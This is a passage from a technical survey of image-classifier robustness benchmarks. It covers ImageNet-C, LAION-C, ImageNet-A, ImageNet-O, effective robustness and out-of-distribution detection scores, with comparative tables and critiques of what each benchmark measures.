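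That result is out of date. Even in 2019, a larger network called ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, so better training alone has removed about ten points. Increasing size helps less reliably. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) compared popular networks on several corruption benchmarks and found that robustness did not necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training set.

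Averaging over many types of damage can also reveal a remedy's side effects. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal filter on every image before classification, the mCE of ResNet-50 rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the filter stripped fine detail from images that had no noise, which made the other types of damage worse. A benchmark of only noisy images would not have shown this.

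ImageNet-P measures whether predictions stay stable under very small changes to an image. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps between neighbouring frames at which the predicted class changes. An 18-layer ResNet had a flip probability of 15.6 percent when the image gradually changed in scale. The flip rate divides a model's flip probability by AlexNet's. Neither measure takes into account whether the predictions are correct, so a classifier that always predicts the same class would have a flip rate of zero, the best possible score.

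### Whether gains carry over to other corruptions

Researchers often make networks more robust through data augmentation, which means training them on randomly altered copies of the images. These copies can resemble a test corruption without being one, so the rule against training on the test corruptions may not keep the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) demonstrated this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of alteration and none with motion blur. The networks trained on overlaid copies with geometric changes did much better on motion-blurred images than a network trained on clean images, probably because several slightly shifted copies of a picture, laid over one another, look like a blur. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than the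 one trained on clean images.

They then measured this resemblance. A network trained on ordinary images turns each picture into a list of numbers, its internal features, and the average change in those features describes an alteration. The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is

d = min_{a∈A} ‖ φ(a) − average φ(c) ‖

where φ is the average change in features, c is the corruption and A is a large sample of the scheme's alterations. The formula uses the closest alteration because a few similar examples are enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

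They compared this distance with test error over 512 training schemes, one for every combination of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so schemes that came closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because the features represent it poorly.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-C-bar from ten corruptions that lie far from the original 15 in this feature space, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. Training schemes designed for robustness did clearly worse on this set than their ImageNet-C scores had suggested. Some still beat ordinary training, so resemblance accounts for only part of the progress on ImageNet-C.

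*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version of the problem, in which developers improve a narrow measure at the expense of the broader quality it stands for. It analyses 74 papers that measured a property such as robustness or fairness alongside ordinary performance. In 62, the researchers also tried to improve that measure, and in 48 they studied how this affected other measures.

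### The realism of two-dimensional damage

The corruptions in ImageNet-C treat a photograph as a flat sheet. Motion blur smears a distant mountain as much as a nearby fence, although in a real photograph taken from a moving car the fence would smear far more. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, published 20 corruptions, most of which take account of the scene's geometry. For fog they use the standard optical formula

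I = R·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where R is the clear image, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance from the camera and β is the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.05 per metre, 61 percent of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, but only 8 percent from one at 50 metres. The near object therefore stays visible while the far one almost disappears.

Most photographs don't record distance, but a second network can estimate it, so the method can be used on ImageNet. Kar and colleagues adjusted the severities so that images lose, on average, as much similarity to their originals as in the two-dimensional set. They tested mainly networks that estimate depth and surface orientation. Methods meant to improve robustness, including training on varied alterations, still failed badly under the new corruptions. The weaknesses also matched those found with compute-intensive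 photorealistic rendering.

The results of Yang and colleagues allow a comparison of all three benchmarks. Among the filters at the start of a network, their method keeps those whose output changes least when an image is damaged, along with altered copies of them. They added the method to various networks and training techniques. The table gives the mCE before and after this addition, and lower is better.

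| Starting point | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, a network from 2014 | 81.6 → 79.7 | 84.6 → 81.1 | 78.6 → 76.9 |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 | 70.1 → 68.8 |
| Label smoothing (training towards less certain labels) | 75.2 → 72.1 | 77.1 → 77.3 | 72.1 → 70.8 |
| AugMix (training on mixtures of altered copies) | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 | 70.3 → 68.3 |

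Every gain on ImageNet-C comes with a smaller gain on the three-dimensional set. On ImageNet-C-bar, the three training techniques show no gain, while VGG19 gains more than it does on ImageNet-C. In these results, more realistic damage changed the conclusion less than different-looking damage did, possibly because the three-dimensional set still consists largely of noise, blur, fog and compression.

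### Web-scale training data and LAION-C

Everything so far assumes that the training images are mostly clean. This is roughly true of ImageNet, but many current image models are trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, including many that are blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer a shift for such models. A high score may then mean only that the training images included this kind of damage.

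They offer three kinds of evidence, using LAION, a public collection of web images, and their own new benchmark, LAION-C. First, they searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures for all four groups. Next, they compared how current models perform on the two benchmarks. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays close to or above 60 percent even as severity increases, while scores on LAION-C are lower and more spread out. Last, they measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections in a network's internal features. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

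The search is the most direct evidence, but it shows only that such pictures exist in the training data, not how common they are. The difficulty comparison is weak evidence because Li and colleagues set the severities of LAION-C so that the highest level would reduce either people or a reference model to guessing, which would make the benchmark hard whatever the training data contained. The distances support the claim that LAION-C is further from the training data, but they do not establish that ImageNet-C is close to it. A stronger test would remove the noisy and blurred pictures from the training data, retrain the model and check whether its ImageNet-C score dropped. The argument is plausible without that test, but nobody can yet say how much of a web-trained model's score comes from having seen such pictures in training.

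LAION-C uses six distortions that are rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with part of another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image in short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes up to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs over it.
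- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. They chose 273 images for each broad class and removed ambiguous ones by hand. Applying six distortions at five levels each produced about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on the set, and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on part of it.

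For the human scores, 19 students sat in a dark cabin and saw each image for 2.5 seconds. They then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a bonus for high accuracy. The practice rounds used other distortions so that the students could not get used to the ones being tested. Each student classified 600 images in the main experiment.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the damaged images still contained enough information to classify. They took a large model trained on LAION and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. The best model is the highest scorer among those with published figures for each distortion.

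| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person | Large model before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

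Fine-tuning raised accuracy on all six distortions, so most of the images can be classified in principle. The improvement also shows how quickly such a benchmark loses its value once its distortions enter the training data, and Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and beat them by a wide margin on the other three. Over all six, the strongest model averaged 67.5 percent, GPT-4o 54.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2. The best human scores, which come from different people because each student saw only two of the distortions, averaged 55.2 percent. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 averaged 19.9 percent. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of every model on distorted images, and Li and colleagues call the change a paradigm shift.

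The best web-trained models do not perform badly on distortions that are almost absent from the web, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress in handling unexpected images. The result also counts against their original suspicion that web-trained models did well on ImageNet-C only because they had seen its corruptions before.

However, the models may not be recognising the objects as people do. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92 percent of the object, and some models still give the right answer, probably by using the visible background. Water around the edges suggests a boat, for example, but a model relying on that clue would be misled by a boat on a trailer. Li and colleagues also compared which images people and models got wrong. Their score is 1 if two observers fail on the same images and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. The scores stayed below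 0.5. Two observers who are each right 60 percent of the time would agree on 52 percent of images by chance, and a score of 0.4 would mean that they agree on about 71 percent.

### Whether artificial distortions predict failures in use

Web-scale training data probably already includes the kinds of damage that cameras really suffer, so a benchmark that tests models on unfamiliar damage has to use kinds that cameras hardly ever produce, such as mosaics of other photographs. Li and colleagues accept this and present LAION-C as a stand-in for challenges that nobody has foreseen. They did not compare its scores with failures in actual use, so it is unclear whether it is a good one.

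Models rank similarly on ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60 percent on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so roughly five out of six pairs of models come in the same order on both. A general ability to cope with damaged images could explain this agreement, but so could the tendency of larger models to do better on most tests.

Yang and colleagues also applied their method to six networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose by 3.0 to 6.3 points on artificially damaged scenes, but for four of the six networks it changed by no more than 0.3 points on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

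The right benchmark depends on the purpose of the test. Artificial fog shows little about how a web-trained model copes with unfamiliar input, so LAION-C is the better choice for testing that. An engineer whose camera will operate in fog needs to know how accurate the model is in fog, whether or not it saw fog in training. ImageNet-C remains useful for this, although the three-dimensional version is closer to what the camera will see. The original corruptions are also still a distribution shift for models trained only on ImageNet, which much of the research on new training methods uses.

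### Control over severity

Synthetic corruption lets researchers control the amount of damage while the label stays the same, which collected photographs rarely allow. Every damaged image has a clean original for comparison, and the same program works on any labelled collection. Researchers have therefore made damaged versions of datasets for object detection and street scenes, and have used increasing levels of damage to track how a model's confidence changes as its accuracy falls.

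Grading the damage also shows where a model breaks down. Before fine-tuning, the large model that Li and colleagues used for their check had an average accuracy of 88 percent on the luminance checkerboard. Its accuracy fell from 99.7 percent at the first level to 90.7 percent at the fourth, then to 56.6 percent at the fifth. On vertical lines it declined much more evenly, from 79.9 percent to 70.1, 50.8, 36.1 and 19.4. An engineer could use these results to decide how much damage to tolerate before the system hands over to a person.

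## Natural adversarial examples and other unaltered test data

Artificial corruptions, such as added fog, change how a photograph looks but not what is in it. They don't cover other situations that occur in real use, such as a fox being far away, half hidden or in a car park. To test for these, researchers collect new photographs and leave them unaltered.

Some of these test sets consist of natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered real inputs chosen because a given model gets them wrong. The best known is ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019).

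A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that is adversarial because of how it was selected. A researcher starts with a large pool of photographs and keeps those that the model misclassifies but in which people can still recognise the object. A photograph of a dog too blurred for anyone to identify does not qualify. An optimised adversarial example, by contrast, contains small changes that an attacker has tailored to one network. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, also calls natural adversarial examples "hard-negative examples".

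Natural and optimised adversarial examples also differ in which models they fool. The photographs in ImageNet-A fooled every model family that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, whereas in earlier work they cite, most optimised examples fooled only networks of the same family as the one under attack.

### The construction of ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues built the dataset in five steps:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion between them would be a glaring one. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out overlapping classes such as "bee" and "honeycomb".
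2. They downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, a website where users post and label pictures of wildlife, and from Flickr and DuckDuckGo.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every photograph. If either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence, they discarded the photograph.
4. They kept at most 15 photographs for each confusion, because some mistakes, such as the one between Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others.
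5. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them.

The dragonfly class began with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks removed 89 percent of them, leaving 8,925, and the cap on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The studentsselected 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs, although they could have found hundreds more with more time. A classifier's error rate on these 80 images therefore doesn't indicate how often it would misclassify an ordinary picture of a dragonfly.

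Ordinary classifiers usually got at least 90 percent of standard ImageNet photographs right for the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, got 2.16 percent right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would get about 90 percent. That estimate somewhat favours people, because students had also chosen the images for clarity.

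The usual ways of improving robustness helped little at the time. Training on mixtures of altered copies (AugMix) raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2 to 3.8 percent, and the best augmentation tested reached 7.3 percent. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images gave 11.4 percent. Fine-tuning on four fifths of ImageNet-A brought no clear improvement on the remaining fifth, which suggests that the mistakes shared no simple pattern. Changing the network's design helped more, and the best convolutional network reached 22.4 percent.

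Those scores are now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6 percent for its largest model, trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs from the web.

### What filtering against one network measures

If g is the filtering network and f the model under test, accuracy on a filtered set is roughly

P( f(x) = y | g(x) ≠ y )

This is the share of g's mistakes that f gets right. The score therefore depends on both how many errors f makes and how many of them g also makes. Suppose ResNet-50 and two other models each misclassify 10 of 100 photographs, so all three are 90 percent accurate. If one of the other models fails on the same ten photographs as ResNet-50, it scores zero on the filtered set, while a model that fails on ten different photographs scores 100 percent.

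Hendrycks and colleagues answer that networks not used to select the images, such as DenseNet-121, also misclassify them. VGG-19, an older design, scored 2.1 percent, and even DeiT-small, a vision transformer without ResNet-50's convolutions, scored only 19 percent. If these models' mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's, they would have scored close to their usual accuracy of about 90 percent. The low scores therefore show that ImageNet-A records more than the quirks of a single network.

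Filtering a test set against one model can make it look nearly impossible at first without making it hard for the next generation of models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A, which was filtered against ResNet-50, against accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. They found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Less accurate networks scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5 percent with 200 classes. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On test sets not filtered against a model, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but progress afterwards was slower.

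Filtering also distorts measures of uncertainty. The network used for filtering misclassifies every image that remains, so any confidence in its predictions counts as overconfidence. Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration on ImageNet-A, but for networks similar to ResNet-50, much of any poor result comes from the filtering.

### Backgrounds and small objects

The photographs in ImageNet-A are also composed differently from those in ImageNet. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, noticed that the target objects were often smaller and the backgrounds more cluttered or unusual. For example, stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore. Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen classifiers mistakenly associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

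To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each photograph, then gave the networks only the contents of the box. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0 to 25.2 percent. EfficientNet-B7 is a much stronger network, and the accuracy of a version trained partly on adversarial examples rose from 44.7 to 59.6 percent. Cropping removed between 18 and 31 percent of the errors made by each of the six networks tested.

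Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network resizes every input to the same size. When Li and colleagues kept the object at about its original size, ResNet-50 scored 16.9 percent, so roughly two thirds of its gain came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object. Chance cannot account for most of this gain. Almost any change would improve on a score of exactly zero, but a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues retrained from scratch scored only 2.2 percent on the full photographs.

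Resolution also explains part of the difficulty. About 13 percent of the objects were at most 28 pixels across after shrinking the photographs to the usual 224 by 224 pixels. The volunteers also removed 127 photographs because they showed objects of several classes or an object nobody could recognise even when told what it was. One of these was labelled "ambulance" but contained no ambulance.

Background and object size therefore explain a substantial minority of the errors. To study the rest, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus from 3,286 photographs that ResNet-50 still misclassified after cropping. They trimmed each photograph until its object filled a normal share of the picture. Two trained volunteers correctly classified 79.5 and 76.7 percent of a sample, while the best network correctly classified 49.6 percent of the whole set.

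Li and colleagues argue that sensitivity to background matters less in practice because many vision systems locate an object before they classify it. This argument is reasonable for those systems, but it doesn't apply to a classifier that receives whole photographs. Their explanation is also compatible with the reply about shared errors, because networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs can all learn to associate stingrays with water and would then all fail on a stingray out of water.

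### Test sets collected without a filter

Other researchers collected new images without consulting a model. Their test sets avoid the dependence on ResNet-50 and differ mainly in what they change.

ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure with as few changes as possible, yet a wide range of networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis that found statistical bias in how the images were selected. Correcting for this bias reduced the drop to an estimated 3.6 points, so it may account for much of the apparent shift.

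ObjectNet deliberately varies the scene. Crowd workers supplied 50,000 photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. A chair might lie on its side, for example. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) still uses these datasets to test models that link images and text. It reports that 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.

ImageNet-R tests a change of medium with 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found most of them by searching Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators then chose the correct matches, and graduate students checked the result. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. Both are clear shifts for a network trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect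 only photographs.

All of these sets borrow ImageNet's classes. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, instead takes its shifts from fields where people use machine learning. Its image data include wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and satellite images from years after the training data. It also contains product reviews by new customers, online comments, program code and molecules. Its standard metrics measure predictive performance, such as average accuracy or accuracy in the worst-performing group, but not calibration or any other aspect of uncertainty.

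### Effective robustness

Like relative corruption error, effective robustness separates a model's robustness from its general accuracy. Taori and colleagues compare each model's accuracy on shifted data with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy to expect at a given standard accuracy. To find it, they plot models trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness, convert both accuracies to log-odds, and fit a straight line.

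Suppose ordinary models with 76 percent accuracy on the standard test set get 64 percent on the shifted set, and those with 80 percent get 69. A new training method raises a model's standard accuracy from 76 to 80 percent and its shifted accuracy from 64 to 70. Five of the six points gained on the shifted set are expected from the higher standard accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is only one point.

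A high value of ρ alone does not make a method useful, because the method may lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the same model with the method applied. Training against optimised perturbations shows why both figures matter. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that it narrowed a ResNet-50's gap in error between ordinary photographs and ImageNet-R from 56.0 to 43.5 points. But the model got worse on both, and the gap narrowed only because error rose more on ordinary photographs, from 7.9 to 25.1 percent, than on ImageNet-R, where it rose from 63.9 to 68.6 percent. The relative robustness was therefore −4.7 points.

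### Whether robustness to artificial damage carries over

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, both artificial and natural. For ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well. Most methods designed for robustness gave little or no effective robustness on these datasets.

The main exception was training on much more data, though the gains were small and unreliable. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. Another, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

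They then tested whether models with high effective robustness to artificial corruption also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24. They reached similar conclusions on other natural shifts, and no single type of artificial shift consistently predicted robustness to all of them. They concluded that robustness to artificial shift often transfers little or not at all to natural shift.

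Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed this conclusion using ImageNet-R. They introduced DeepAugment, which passes training images through a second network with distorted weights to produce strange but recognisable copies. Combined with AugMix, it reduced a ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9 to 53.2 percent. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.0 percent, so better accuracy on them cannot explain the gain.

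They also gathered 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these, and the same combination did best. They called the gains on real images a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" reports much less favourable results on other shifts. The networks were trained to classify shopfronts in Google Street View images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested on images that differed in one factor at a time. Error rose from 27.2 to 28.6 percent on images from an older camera, and to 56.7 percent on images from France. AugMix reduced the error on the French images only to 55.4 percent, and DeepAugment increased it. On photographs of clothing that differed in size, viewpoint or how much of the garment was visible, no method did much better than expected from its performance on ordinary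 test images.

The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and reported an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. They say that particular kinds of artificial corruption may predict particular natural shifts, but they reject an average over many corruptions as a general measure of robustness. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found no method that improved robustness on every shift, and they recommend testing on several.

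Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of test data. Drawings and blurred photographs differ from ordinary photographs in texture and fine detail, which augmentation also alters, but French shopfronts differ in their architecture, which a network can't learn from added noise. Similarly, Mintun and colleagues found that augmentation generally improved robustness to artificial corruptions more when the training images resembled the corrupted test images.

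ImageNetV2 is also a weak test of transfer. If its true accuracy drop is closer to 3.6 points than to 11–14, methods have little lost accuracy to recover, and a low correlation on it is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. However, Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern on other test sets, so this objection does not overturn their result.

The Flickr photographs support using artificial blur as a substitute for real blur, but this evidence does not cover weather or lighting, where the gains Yang and colleagues made on artificial damage mostly disappeared. An engineer who expects a particular shift should therefore collect some real examples of it, even if artificial ones are good enough for choosing between methods early on.

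### Scores in 2025 and web training data

The table gives accuracy in percent for two large image models from 2025. The Perception Encoder classifies images "zero-shot", which means that it compares each image with a short text for every class and needs no training on ImageNet's labels. *DINOv3* (2025) leaves the network unchanged and trains only a final layer on ImageNet, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

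| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes | Perception Encoder | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,000 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | 92.6 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | 96.5 | 91.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | 76.5 | 71.3 |

The Perception Encoder scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. ImageNet-A uses only 200 classes that are easy to tell apart, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes include similar breeds of terrier. The higher score therefore doesn't show that unusual photographs have become easier to classify than ordinary ones. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch are low partly because it has more classes than ImageNet-A.

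The score on ImageNet-A is also slightly above the old human estimate of 90 percent. But that estimate was rough and some photographs have wrong or doubtful labels, so it is safer to conclude that ImageNet-A no longer separates the best models from people than that the models perform better.

Both size and resolution probably contributed to the rise. The smallest *Perception Encoder* model, whose image network has about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest model's, drew on the same collection of web images and scored 62.4 percent on ImageNet-A. It also received images 224 pixels wide instead of 448, which matters because the test set has so many small objects. On the ordinary validation set, the two models were only seven points apart.

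As with artificial corruption, ImageNet-R may not be a shift for web-trained models, because the web is full of cartoons and sketches. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion Instagram images reduced a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5 to 24.2 percent, but Instagram also has many artistic renditions. In a more controlled comparison, pretraining a ResNet-50 on ten times as many labelled images from the full ImageNet collection reduced the error only from 63.9 to 62.8 percent. They concluded that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift for the Instagram-pretrained network without examining the Instagram images.

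The comparison suggests that the kind of training images mattered more than their number, but it isn't conclusive. The Instagram collection was about a hundred times larger than the other, and the two networks differed in size.

A model's training data might contain the ImageNet-A test photographs themselves. Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that training images from the internet might come from the same sources as the test set, which was collected from public websites. A model could then have been trained on a test photograph with a caption naming the object. Removing exact copies from the training data would solve this problem, but it would not remove a model's general familiarity with cartoons, because thousands of other cartoons would remain.

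ObjectNet offers a partial check on whether models score well because they saw the test photographs in training. Crowd workers took its photographs for the dataset under set conditions, so copies could have reached the web only after the dataset appeared. The Perception Encoder scores 88.2 percent on ObjectNet, which suggests that recognising familiar test photographs is not the main reason for its high scores. However, its web training data may still have included many photographs of objects in unusual positions, such as chairs lying on their sides.

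## Classes the model has never seen

Every photograph in ImageNet-A belongs to one of ImageNet's classes, so a good enough model can label it correctly. When a photograph shows a class the model has never seen, every label the model can give is wrong, so accuracy is either undefined or zero for every model. A benchmark can then judge only the uncertainty score, by checking whether it is higher for these images than for images of known classes. The test needs a fixed list of classes, so it has no direct counterpart for models that predict a number.

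### The maximum-softmax baseline

A detector gives each image a score S(x) and flags the image as foreign if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence with the sign reversed:

S(x) = −maxₖ pₖ(x)

where pₖ(x) is the softmax probability of class k. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this maximum-softmax baseline in 2016. It needs no extra training, and Li and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, still described it as highly competitive in 2025.

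Researchers often set the threshold so that 95 percent of images from known classes pass, then report the share of images from unseen classes that also pass. Suppose a model trained on animals assigns confidence above 0.4 to 950 of 1,000 animal photographs. If 300 of 500 airplane photographs also exceed 0.4, the detector's false acceptance rate is 60 percent.

The baseline is weaker when there are many classes. Basart points out that many ImageNet classes look alike, so a classifier may split its probability among several of them and make a familiar image seem to come from an unseen class. Suppose a terrier gets raw scores of 10 for Norwich terrier, 10 for Norfolk terrier and 0 for candle. Its top probability is only 0.5, while an image from an unseen class with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 gets 0.79. The baseline therefore rates the terrier as more likely to be from an unseen class. Basart instead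 uses the largest raw score, or maximum logit, which is 10 for the terrier and 2 for the other image.

### ImageNet-O

Early tests for ImageNet classifiers took their images of unseen classes from sources quite unlike ImageNet, such as close-ups of textures or computer-generated blobs. A detector can pick out some of these from fine-grained image statistics alone. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, to make the test harder and more realistic.

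Hendrycks and colleagues started with ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet collection, and deleted the 1,000 standard classes. The remaining images came from the same collection process as those in the standard classes, so they should differ mainly in class. The researchers kept the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. This is the same adversarial filtration used for ImageNet-A, but here it targets the maximum-softmax detector.

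The familiar images in the test are 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, 50 from each of 200 standard classes. Hendrycks and colleagues score detectors by AUPR, with foreign images as the target. Since 2,000 of the 12,000 images are foreign, the chance level is 16.67 percent. A detector that ranked every foreign image as more familiar than every familiar one would get the lowest possible score, about 9 percent.

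ResNet-50 scored 16.20 percent and DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, scored 16.11, both slightly below chance. The best network tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached 24.8. Over more than ten models, the maximum logit did slightly worse than the baseline. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores show how hard the set was then.

A picture of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* is one of the harder cases for a model trained on ImageNet. Triceratops is the only dinosaur among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the model could learn to recognize it by features that most dinosaurs share. Because softmax can only assign probability to known classes, "triceratops" with high confidence is a sensible answer for a *T. rex*, but it is the wrong output for a detector of unseen classes.

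### Near and far test sets in OpenOOD

Researchers call foreign classes "near" if they resemble the known ones (for example, *T. rex* for a model trained on triceratops) and "far" if they do not. For years, research teams chose their own combinations of the two, which made results hard to compare. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 100 papers, found no consistent choice of datasets, and ran 40 methods under common rules. Tuning data had to be separate from test data, and any foreign images used in training had to come from classes absent from the test.

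| Known classes | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet, 200 or 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR collections, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by content, counting a set as near if its images show objects, as CIFAR's own do. ImageNet covers too many kinds of object for this, so they sorted its sets by how well existing detectors performed. Near sets are therefore harder for ImageNet classifiers partly because they were chosen that way. Sets that are near in content are not always harder. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the maximum-softmax baseline has an AUROC of 80.3 percent on the near sets and only 77.8 percent on the far ones.

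No method won everywhere. The table gives AUROC in percent for five scores, where 50 is chance.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Distance to nearest training images (KNN) | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
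| Altered internal activations (ASH) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH was the best of the scores that Zhang and colleagues applied to an ordinary ImageNet network, but on CIFAR-10 it was more than ten points worse than the baseline. KNN showed nearly the opposite pattern, comparing better with the other scores on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. A researcher who tested only on small images like CIFAR-10's would therefore choose the wrong method for larger ones like ImageNet's.

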